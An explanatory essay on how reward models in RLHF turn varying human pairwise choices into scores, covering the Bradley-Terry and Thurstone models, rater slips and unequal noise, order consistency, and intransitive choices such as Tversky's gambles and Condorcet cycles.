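# What variability in human choices signals for reward modeling

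## How varying choices become a reward score

Developers train a reward model on human judgements to give each answer a single score, which they then use to train another AI system or to select among its outputs. Most of the judgements are choices between pairs, in which a person reads a question with two candidate answers and picks the better one. The same person may choose differently on different days, and two people may disagree about the same pair. Training converts this variation into differences between scores, so what a difference means depends on why the choices varied.

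Reward modeling is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward comes from the rules in chess and from an answer key in arithmetic, but there is no rule for scoring a poem or deciding which of two explanations is clearer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer.

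### From two answers to one record

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) divides the standard pipeline into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then train a reward model on human choices between two answers. Finally, they train the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model without moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

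Work on the reward model begins with a prompt, the text a user sends. Lambert's *Lecture 2* uses the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and adds that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The other attributes the color to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". A rater picks the first answer, and the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer become one record in the dataset.

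Developers ask people to choose between answers because the alternatives, writing answers or grading them, are harder. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. Grades are hard to compare, since one rater's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives inconsistent reward values as the reason for showing people two outputs at a time. However, a choice is only relative, so one answer is recorded as better even when both are wrong.

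Often the task is a forced choice: the rater must pick one of the two options and cannot say "no preference". Not every interface works this way. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work which has no middle and so makes every rater lean one way. Even where raters do grade the strength of their preference, developers usually reduce the grade to chosen and rejected before training. A rater who found A slightly better then leaves the same record as one who found it far better. (Llama 2 was an exception. Its developers added a term that widened the score gap for strongly preferred answers, and, as Lambert notes, they dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.)

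### The Bradley-Terry formula

Write p(A,B) for the choice probability, the share of occasions on which raters choose A over B. To get from such probabilities to scores, developers need a rule that links the two, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. In its original form each option has a positive strength s, and

p(A,B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

An option of strength 7 beats an option of strength 3 seven times in ten. A neural network more naturally outputs numbers that can be negative, so Lambert substitutes s = exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) then gives the form that reward modeling uses:

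p(A,B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the scores differ by 1 and an 88% chance if they differ by 2.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no score, including zero, has meaning by itself. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the probabilities unchanged. The comparisons therefore don't show whether a good answer about the sky is better than a good answer about tax.

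Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d, the loss (the quantity that training makes small) is

L = −log σ(r(c) − r(d)).

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer already scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower, so records that contradict the current scores produce the largest corrections. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. The procedure is based on the idea that each answer has one fixed but unknown human-preference reward for the learner to recover, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) states this idea outright.

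The last stage uses the scores. Raheja and Pochhi give its objective as the average score minus β times a measure of how far the system has moved from its starting point, where β is a number that the developers set. The best possible system under this objective gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(r/β).

Here too, only the differences between scores matter. If A scores higher than B by some gap, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(gap/β). When β is small, even a modest gap makes A almost certain to be chosen over B.

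### Human comparisons in current training

Much of the training done in 2026 needs no human rater because software can check a proof or run a test, but developers still use human comparisons for the rest. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on an open model, describes a main training stage with 21 environments, from mathematics and code to safety and chat. It also describes a separate RLHF stage, run after the software-engineering training, "to improve instruction-following behavior, robustness, and overall interaction quality". The human judgements for the RLHF stage come from two existing collections and newly gathered preference data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a version of the successor trained mainly by RLHF to be good at chat, again with new preference data.

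Companies with closed models disclose less. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks that paid workers do to help improve its models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data in the post-training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions preference data in reinforcement learning but does not specify whether people or AI systems supplied it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) refers to vendors and experienced professionals who create data but does not mention comparisons. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. Some developers buy no new judgements. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026), for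 example, uses an existing open reward model.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) turns human judgements into a reward for how AI agents handle private information. Each training prompt has between two and six annotators, with a median of two. With so few annotators, whether they agree depends partly on who is chosen. If 70% of a population prefers option A and 30% prefers option B, two raters drawn at random will both pick A 49% of the time, both pick B 9% of the time, and disagree 42% of the time.

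Some newer reward models, such as Nvidia's, replace the Bradley-Terry formula with a language model that writes its verdict on the answers as text. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several works in which these generative models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. But their training reward still depends on how well the predicted ranking matches a recorded one, so the question of what the recorded choices mean applies to them too.

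### Seventy to thirty

Suppose the prompt asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A is a careful paragraph, correct in every detail. Answer B is one line and roughly right. A hundred raters judge the pair once each, and 70 pick A while 30 pick B. (Another hundred raters might have split 66 to 34. Leave that aside, and take 0.7 as the true choice probability.)

Call the score gap g. During training each choice of A pushes g up with a force of 1 − σ(g), and each choice of B pushes it down with a force of σ(g). The fit settles where the two sides balance:

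70 × (1 − σ(g)) = 30 × σ(g).

This gives σ(g) = 0.7, so g = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. That value best fits these hundred judgements, but a real reward model fits thousands of pairs at once and may miss it slightly.

Lambert describes whether disagreement between raters is noise or signal as an open question in the field. A 70 to 30 split can be either, and the four scenarios below all produce one.

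In World 1, everyone mildly prefers A but mistakenly chooses B 30% of the time, through haste or misreading. A designer would want to give everyone A and not count any of the 30 choices of B as evidence that someone wants B. The number of mistakes may still be worth knowing, since people plausibly make more of them when two answers are close.

In World 2, 40 of the 100 raters firmly prefer A. The other 60 are indifferent but have to pick one, so they toss a coin and split 30 to each side. A is the right answer to give, since 40 people gain by it and no one loses. The designer would also want to know that most raters did not care, because with a "no preference" button everyone who stated a preference would have chosen A, and paying the indifferent 60 to judge this pair again would waste money.

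Everyone in World 3 prefers A when thinking of accuracy and B when thinking of brevity, and accuracy comes to mind 70% of the time. None of the choices is mistaken or random. The designer needs to know which concern the user has at that moment, since someone storing food for a baby is better served by the careful paragraph (A) and someone standing at the open fridge by the single line (B). Training for a third answer that is both accurate and short might be even better.

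In World 4, 70 raters always want A and 30 always want B. More attentive raters or clearer instructions would not change the split. Giving everyone A leaves the same 30 people with the answer they like less every time, so a designer would want to fit the answer to the user, if there is a way to tell which group each user belongs to. Otherwise, someone has to decide whose preference to follow, and majority vote is only one possible rule.

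The worlds differ in how much of the variation is within each person and how much is between people. If a rater saw the same pair many times, with no memory of earlier answers, they would pick A some share q of the time. Choices vary within a person when q is strictly between 0 and 1, and between people when q differs across raters. A single choice by a random rater has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This equals the average of q(1 − q) over all raters (the variation within people) plus the variance of q across raters (the variation between people).

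| World | Each rater's q | Variance within people | Variance between people | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mild preference with errors | 0.7 for everyone | 0.21 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 2. Firm preference and indifference | 1 for 40 raters, 0.5 for 60 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| 3. Accuracy or brevity in mind | 0.7 for everyone | 0.21 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 4. Two groups | 1 for 70 raters, 0 for 30 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.85 |

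The last column is constant because the loss depends only on the two totals, 70 and 30. Each record contains only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, so it omits who the rater was, what they had in mind and how much they cared. Sorting the judgements by rater would still not separate Worlds 1 and 3, which have the same values in every column, so telling all four worlds apart requires other kinds of data.

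Training treats the 0.85 the same way whichever world produced it. If a system starts out equally likely to give A or B, then with β = 1 the system that maximizes the objective gives A 70% of the time. With β = 0.1 the odds of A over B become (7/3)^10, about 4,800 to 1, so B almost never appears. The designer wanted that result in Worlds 1 and 2. But in World 3 the person at the open fridge gets a paragraph, and in World 4 the 30 people who always want B almost never see it.

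## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes about error

The usual justification for the Bradley-Terry formula describes something close to World 1, in which everyone prefers answer A but sometimes picks B by mistake. Choices vary there because of random error around a fixed preference. If 30% of the choices go to B, a developer learns that the two answers are fairly close, at least for these raters, but can learn nothing more from who erred or when.

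### Noisy impressions

A person who compares the same two handwriting samples on several days will not always pick the same one. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone explained this by supposing that each sample's perceived quality fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever sample seems better at that moment. His full equation allows some samples to fluctuate more than others. The simplest version, Case V, gives every sample the same amount of normally distributed (bell-curve) fluctuation. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal fluctuations to be more useful.

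Write u(A) for the typical value of answer A and e(A) for the error on one occasion. The rater picks A over B when

u(A) + e(A) > u(B) + e(B).

With normal errors, this gives Thurstone's Case V. It gives the Bradley-Terry model if the errors instead follow a Gumbel distribution, where the probability that e is at most x is exp(−exp(−x)). The Gumbel curve is a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the right. The errors must also be independent (one doesn't affect another) and identically distributed (all come from the same curve).

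Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short derivation and credits the result to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley. If e has a Gumbel distribution, then T = exp(−e) has an exponential distribution, the distribution of the waiting time for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment. Flip the signs in the inequality above, take exponentials of both sides and write s for exp(u). The rater then picks A when

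T(A) / s(A) < T(B) / s(B).

Each side is now a waiting time, with rate s(A) for A and s(B) for B, so the choice works like a race that the better answer tends to finish sooner. The probability that A finishes first is

∫ s(A) exp(−s(A)t) × exp(−s(B)t) dt = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

with t running from zero to infinity. The first factor is the density for A finishing at time t, and the second is the probability that B is still running. The right-hand side is the original Bradley-Terry formula, so the learned score is an estimate of u, up to a constant. (The race also extends to more than two options: *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023) uses the order of finishing to get probabilities for whole rankings.)

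The derivation also fixes the unit of the score. A Gumbel error has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so a score gap of 1 means that two answers differ by about 78% of the typical error in judging one of them. If every rater's errors halved, every score gap would double even though the answers stayed the same.

### The odds rule

R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without describing any mental process. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states his choice axiom for sets of any size. The probability of picking A from a large set equals the probability that the pick falls in a smaller set within it that contains A, times the probability of picking A when only the smaller set is available. Equivalently, the odds of picking A over B stay the same whatever else is available. Luce proved that if no choice probability is zero, the axiom holds exactly when each option has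 a positive strength and people choose it with probability proportional to that strength.

For pairs, the consequence is that odds multiply:

odds(A,C) = odds(A,B) × odds(B,C).

If p(A,B) = p(B,C) = 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1 that A beats B and that B beats C. Under the Bradley-Terry model these odds multiply, so the odds that A beats C must be 16 to 1, which gives p(A,C) = 16/17, or about 0.94. Real choices can break this rule, so data could test it.

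Other models of error give different answers for the same case. Thurstone's Case V puts p(A,C) at about 0.954. Yellott also discusses a model that Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969. In this model, each option has a threshold, which is lower for better options, and a level of excitation fluctuates from moment to moment. If the level passes only one threshold, the person picks that option. If it passes both, they pick at random, and if it passes neither, they wait for another level. Dawkins's model gives 1 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.92.

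According to Yellott, all three models fit Dawkins's own data very well. A researcher would need about 1,200 judgements of A against C to separate 0.941 from 0.954 by two standard errors, even if both 0.8 figures were exact. Reward modeling datasets have far fewer judgements per pair. In most of them, each answer appears in only one comparison, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*.

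Even perfect data on pairs would not determine the error distribution. Yellott proved that some other distributions give exactly the same pair probabilities as the Gumbel, and that only the Gumbel remains possible once people also choose among three options at a time. Yellott also gives a reason to expect the Gumbel. Suppose someone chooses among coffee, tea and milk, and then chooses again from a table with ten identical cups of each. The chance of taking coffee should plausibly be the same both times, and among models with independent, identically distributed errors, only the one with Gumbel errors guarantees this. The argument is reasonable for drinks, but it does not show that people's errors follow a Gumbel distribution when they compare two paragraphs.

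### What it takes to read a score as quality

A score measures quality only if every answer to a prompt has one value, the same for all raters on all occasions. If so, average choices cannot form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because A's value would have to be higher than itself.

The model also assumes that errors are independent and have the same spread for every answer and every rater. Thurstone considered two ways independence could fail. A rater in a generous mood may judge both samples more favorably, which does no harm because the shift cancels out in the comparison. But if a good sample makes the other look worse than usual, the two errors go in opposite directions and the fitted gap overstates the difference.

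Finally, the model treats how often raters choose A over B as a measure of how much better A is. Suppose two answers are identical except that one has a glaring typo, and 99 out of 100 raters choose the clean one. The fitted gap is ln 99, or about 4.6. On another prompt, two answers give different doses of a medicine, and one dose is dangerous. Only 20 raters spot the danger. The other 80 guess and split evenly, so 60 choose the safe answer and the fitted gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. By this measure the typo matters about 11 times as much as the dangerous dose, because the frequency of a choice depends on how easily raters notice a difference as well as on how much it matters.

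### The same probabilities without mistakes

These are all assumptions about why raters choose as they do, and the Bradley-Terry formula can hold even when they are false. Sun and colleagues derive it from raters who always make the same choice between the same two answers. Each rater has a fixed personal bias for or against each answer, adds it to the answer's common value, and picks the answer with the higher total. Choices vary only because the developer samples different raters. If the biases follow a Gumbel distribution across the population, the formula holds exactly for every pair.

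A fitted gap of 0.85 then describes World 4, where no one has made an error. Sun and colleagues note that the same formula follows if the values are fixed and each comparison is random. It can also follow from a drift-diffusion process, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold.

Thurstone's equations describe a single observer who judges each pair many times. Applying them to a group whose members judge each pair once requires a further assumption, which Thurstone thought safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Raters who disagree about whether answers should be long or short are arguably split in this way.

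A good fit to the Bradley-Terry model is evidence about the pattern of choice probabilities, not about what causes it. Even if the model predicts new choices well, that doesn't show that the minority choices are mistakes.

### When data fit the model, and what happens when they don't

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the dataset and make no assumption about raters. They show that a Bradley-Terry model can represent the choice probabilities if and only if each answer can be given a positive number h such that, for every pair the dataset compares, the odds of choosing one answer over the other equal the ratio of their h values. Each answer's score is then ln h.

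A prompt with only two answers always meets this condition as long as neither answer wins every time, because two scores can always be chosen whose ratio equals the odds. The condition can fail only when comparisons form a loop, as when raters compare A with B, B with C, and A with C. It therefore never fails within a single prompt in datasets with one pair per prompt, but the fit is still limited because one network has to score similar answers to different prompts in similar ways.

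Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees the Bradley-Terry model fits. For each prompt, the collector draws the winning answer from one pile and, independently, the losing answer from another. Suppose answer A makes up 60% of the winners' pile and 20% of the losers' pile, B makes up 30% of both, and C makes up 10% and 50%. A beats B in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the draws, and B beats A in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. These 3-to-1 odds equal the ratio of A's h (0.6/0.2 = 3) to B's h (0.3/0.3 = 1), and the same holds for the other pairs.

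The score here measures how much more common an answer is among winners than among losers. A developer could take winners from a strong language model and losers from a weak one, without anyone comparing answers, and the Bradley-Terry formula would fit the data perfectly. Conversely, any choice probabilities that fit the model could be produced by drawing winners from one pile of answers and losers from another.

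Pukdee and colleagues warn that the formula may not fit when someone creates the winning answer by editing the losing one, because the two answers then depend on each other. This dependence does not prove a misfit, since dependent draws can still happen to produce odds of the right form.

When the data do not fit, training still returns scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the training loss equals a constant plus the average mismatch between the true choice probability p and the fitted probability q, where the mismatch for one pair is

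p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when q = p. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the dataset. With enough data, training therefore finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, but which approximation is closest depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

Suppose all raters rank A above B above C but click the wrong button on one judgement in five, regardless of the pair. They then choose the higher-ranked option with probability 0.8 in all three pairs. But if the probability is 0.8 for A against B and for B against C, the odds rule requires 0.94 for A against C. The table shows the best fit for three ways of dividing the comparisons.

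| Comparisons A–B : B–C : A–C | Fitted gap, A over B | Fitted p(A,B) | Fitted p(A,C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 10 : 10 : 1 | 1.31 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The raters behave identically in every row, but the gap between A and B is almost twice as large in the last row as in the middle one. At least one probability is wrong in every row.

An experiment by Pukdee and colleagues shows the same thing with a neural network. They generated choices among 16 artificial items, once from a true Bradley-Terry model and once from an altered version that broke the odds rule but whose closest Bradley-Terry approximation was the original model. With 131,072 comparisons, the networks trained on the two datasets came close to the same scores. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities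 fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley-Terry data and from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the altered data. More data brought the second network closer to the best approximation, but part of its error came from the Bradley-Terry formula and would remain with any amount of data.

### Slips

The misclicks in the example are random, but they aren't the kind of error the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Gumbel errors become rarer as the gap between the answers grows and almost vanish when it is very large, whereas a rater can misclick and record the opposite of what they meant on any pair.

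In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing systems on people's choices between short video clips. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because the chance of human error does not fall to zero even when the difference in reward between clips is extreme. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated raters, also has separate settings for errors that depend on that difference and for a fixed probability of flipping the choice.

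If raters flip their choice with probability f, the recorded choice probability for a real gap g is

p = f + (1 − 2f) σ(g).

If f = 0.1, p is at most 0.9, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit can assign a single pair a gap of at most ln 9, or about 2.2.

| Real gap | Recorded p with 10% slips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 2.19 |

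Small gaps shrink by about a fifth, while the difference between a gap of 4 and a gap of 8 almost disappears. (The correction that Christiano and colleagues used implies a higher ceiling. A random answer is right half the time, so 10% random answers mean 5% wrong ones, and the ceiling is ln 19, or about 2.9.) The ceiling applies to each pair separately. If raters compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, the fitted gaps add up, and A can end up 4.4 above C.

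Building slips into the model removes the ceiling, but the developer then has to know how common slips are. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues did not explain why they assumed 10% of answers were random, and fits that share to the data instead. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates a flip rate on comparisons kept out of training, because the training comparisons give too low an estimate. This is presumably because a flexible model can fit some flipped choices as though raters had meant them.

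Identifying the flip rate also requires assuming that it is below one half, meaning that raters are right more often than wrong. A rate of 0.9 with every score reversed predicts exactly the same choices as a rate of 0.1.

We can't estimate the slip rate from a single pair. A split of 70 to 30 fits a gap of 0.85 with no slips, a gap of 1.1 with 10% slips, or an enormous gap with 30% slips. Estimating the rate requires pairs so unequal in quality that any disagreement must come from slips, and picking those pairs requires some knowledge of quality from a source other than the choices.

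### Unequal noise

Thurstone's companion article, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, uses three handwriting samples to examine unequal errors. Suppose the standard deviation of judges' opinions is 1 for sample A, 1.5 for B and 2.25 for C. On the same scale, B is better than A by 1, and C is better than B by 1.5. The better sample wins 71% of the time in both comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model fit to either pair alone gives a gap of about 0.90, even though the difference between C and B is one and a half times the difference between B and A.

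Thurstone thought it safe to assume that impressions of each item vary by the same amount when people compare lifted weights, where careful experimenters use cylinders that look alike and keep them at the same temperature. He thought the assumption "hardly likely" to hold for English compositions, and answers from a language model are surely more like compositions. The same reader may find a long essay thoughtful one day and padded the next, while a short factual reply leaves little room for different impressions.

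Raters also differ in how often they err. Sun and colleagues describe a rater's ability with a number, here called k, and the rater picks the better answer with probability σ(k × gap). A rater with k = 0 guesses at random, and one with a very large k makes almost no mistakes. If a rater with k = 2 judges one set of prompts and a rater with k = 0.5 judges another, the same difference in quality produces a fitted gap four times as large in the first set.

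The problem remains when different raters judge the same pairs. If half the raters are nearly perfect and half guess, a quarter of all choices are wrong even for very unequal answers, so the fitted gap for any single pair cannot exceed ln 3, or about 1.1. If the records don't identify the raters, this mixture looks the same as a group in which every rater errs a quarter of the time.

Sun and colleagues also calculate how often raters would pick the better answer if the quality of a language model's answers to one prompt followed a normal distribution. The result depends only on k² times the variance of quality. When this product is 1, raters label about 67% of pairs correctly, and when it is 10, about 84%. An improvement in agreement could therefore mean that the raters got better or that the answers differed more in quality.

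### Is the order enough?

The Bradley-Terry model's assumptions about error may not matter much. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, a property they call order consistency. Transforming the scores without changing their order may change the predicted choice probabilities, but in their view it does not affect the result of optimizing against the scores. They note that a Bradley-Terry model is only one way to get order consistency. Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that looks at each answer separately and predicts whether it won or lost. They tested both approaches in more than 12,000 training runs and found the classifier effective.

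Some uses of a reward model depend only on the order of its scores. If a system writes 20 answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, the sizes of the gaps between scores make no difference. Raters' mistakes don't change the order of any one pair either, as long as raters judge that pair correctly more than half the time.

The formal guarantee applies in fewer cases than the argument does. It requires the learned ordering to agree with almost all the recorded choices. In one setting of the theorem, guaranteeing the right order on roughly 91% of pairs requires 99.95% agreement and raters who are right at least 99.5% of the time on nearly every pair. When choices on a pair split 70 to 30, no ordering can agree with more than 70% of them.

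The proof also assumes that a rater's chance of being right depends only on the gap. This rules out unequal noise between answers, which can reverse the order. In another of Thurstone's examples, samples B and C are equally good and both better than A, but judges' opinions of C vary far more. B then beats A perhaps 90 or 95% of the time, while C beats A only 70 or 80% of the time. If C were instead slightly better than B, the choice probabilities could be 0.93 for B over A, 0.75 for C over A and 0.52 for C over B. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best Bradley-Terry fit would put B above C by about 0.22, even though C is better and most judges who compared the two directly picked C.

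The other reply to Sun and colleagues is that reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, since it multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by exp(gap/β). Suppose two answers have a real gap of 8 and equal starting probabilities, and β = 1. With accurate scores, the system would give the worse answer about once in 3,000 times. With scores fitted to choices that contain 10% slips, it would give the worse answer 10% of the time, as often as the raters slipped.

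*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) changes the gaps between scores on purpose, because training depends on their size as well as on the order of the answers. It replaces each score r with ln σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The order stays the same, but improvements to already good answers count for less. Moving from 2 points below the reference to the reference adds 1.43 to the new score, while moving from 2 points above to 4 points above adds only 0.11.

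The gaps between a reward model's scores also affect how fast a system learns from them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the scores across the answers that a system currently tends to give. It proves that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. A system can therefore learn far more slowly from a reward model that orders every pair correctly than from a much less accurate one, if the accurate model gives likely answers nearly equal scores. The paper's experiments, on language models with up to 8 billion parameters, supported the theory.

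If a reward model's score gaps are all too small by the same factor, developers can correct them by normalizing the scores, which Razin and colleagues note is common practice. Normalizing would also undo the effect of raters who are all equally careless. But no single factor can correct gaps that are too small on some prompts and too large on others. In the earlier example, both pairs were ranked correctly, but the clean answer scored 4.6 above the one with the typo, while the safe dose scored only 0.41 above the dangerous one. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the system that maximizes the objective gives the clean answer 99% of the time and the safe dose only 60% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the safe dose to about 98%, but at the start of training the push towards it is still only an eleventh as strong as the push towards correct spelling.

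## Cycles in average choices and the mixture explanation

The Bradley-Terry model rules out cycles in which most choices favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, yet people's choices sometimes form one. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that some people's preferences are themselves cyclic. Other researchers replied that a person whose ranking of the options is consistent on each occasion can still produce the same cycle if the ranking changes between occasions.

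### Transitivity with and without probabilities

A preference is transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This definition assumes fixed preferences, so choices that vary need a version stated in probabilities.

*CurmElo*, a paper on producing rankings from forced choices, lists three versions of transitivity for choice probabilities. When p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 0.5, weak stochastic transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least 0.5, moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C), and strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger. For example, if p(A,B) is 0.6 and p(B,C) is 0.8, p(A,C) must be at least 0.5 under the weak version, 0.6 under the moderate version and 0.8 under the strong version.

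Most of the dispute is about the weak version, which treats whichever option a person picks more often as the one they prefer, whether they pick it 51% or 99% of the time.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a sensible-looking rule that leads to cycles. An employer cares more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose applicants X, Y and Z have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and 6, 4 and 2 years of experience. The employer picks X over Y and Y over Z for their experience, but Z over X for the higher IQ score.

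This rule is a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because the employer considers the attributes in order of importance, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter and then by second. It is a semiorder because small differences count as ties. A rater could apply the same rule to answers by picking the more accurate one, unless the difference in accuracy is small, in which case the rater picks the shorter one.

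To test whether people choose this way, Tversky used five gambles. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each step from a to e cut the payoff by 25 cents and raised the probability of winning by 1/24, so e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. The average winnings rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. Participants saw the payoff as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose by payoff when two gambles were adjacent and by probability when they were far apart.

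Eighteen Harvard students came to a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices already leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose from each of the ten pairs of gambles 20 times. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier choices. The table shows how often the first participant chose the gamble in each row over the gamble in each column.

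| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| b | | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| c | | | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| d | | | | 0.85 |

When choosing between neighboring options, this student took the higher payoff at least 75% of the time, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. The majority choices form several cycles, such as a over c, c over e, and e over a.

Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the direction Tversky predicted, and the violations were statistically significant by his test for five of them. One participant described almost exactly the predicted rule in an interview afterwards. Asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." Tversky also showed 36 other students several sets of gambles. Thirteen of them showed the pattern with the original set, but only six did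 when the steps in probability were twice as large. This fits the rule, since larger steps are harder to ignore.

Tversky held that violations of weak stochastic transitivity "cannot be attributable to inconsistency alone". In 1985, however, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in his statistical test. When choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, the closest probabilities that satisfy it lie on the edge of the allowed region, where some of them equal 0.5, so the standard chi-square distribution is wrong. With the right distribution, they found only one of the violations significant.

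Few researchers noticed the correction. A later review found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, have since applied more accurate methods to the same data and found significant violations for three of the eight participants, rather than one.

### The nearest meeting place

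Even a significant cycle in majority choices doesn't show that anyone has intransitive preferences. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) explains why with a story about a student named Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week. Each time, Jim offers her two of three meeting places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). After 30 offers of each pair, she has chosen A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times and C over A 20 times, so Jim starts to doubt that she is rational.

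His adviser explains that she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught.

| Day | She teaches next to | Places from nearest to farthest |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | A, B, C |
| Wednesday | B | B, C, A |
| Friday | C | C, A, B |

A is nearer than B on Monday and Friday, B is nearer than C on Monday and Wednesday, and C is nearer than A on Wednesday and Friday. She therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. Yet she always follows one rule without mistakes, and her ranking of the three places is transitive on any given day.

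The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in voting in 1785. If three voters hold the three rankings in the table, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Weak stochastic transitivity applies majority rule to choices across occasions, so it can fail even when the ranking on each occasion is transitive.

Three raters with these rankings would produce the same cycle in a preference dataset, even though each rater is consistent. A cycle in pooled choices can therefore come from one person whose evaluation changes with the occasion (as in World 3) or from people who want different things (as in World 4).

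### The triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues' alternative to weak stochastic transitivity is a mixture model, in which each choice comes from one of several preference orders, each with its own probability. The choice probability p(A,B) is the total probability of all the orders that put A above B. Jim's adviser has three orders, each with a probability of one third. Although the model puts no restriction on the probabilities of the orders, it can't explain every possible pattern of choices.

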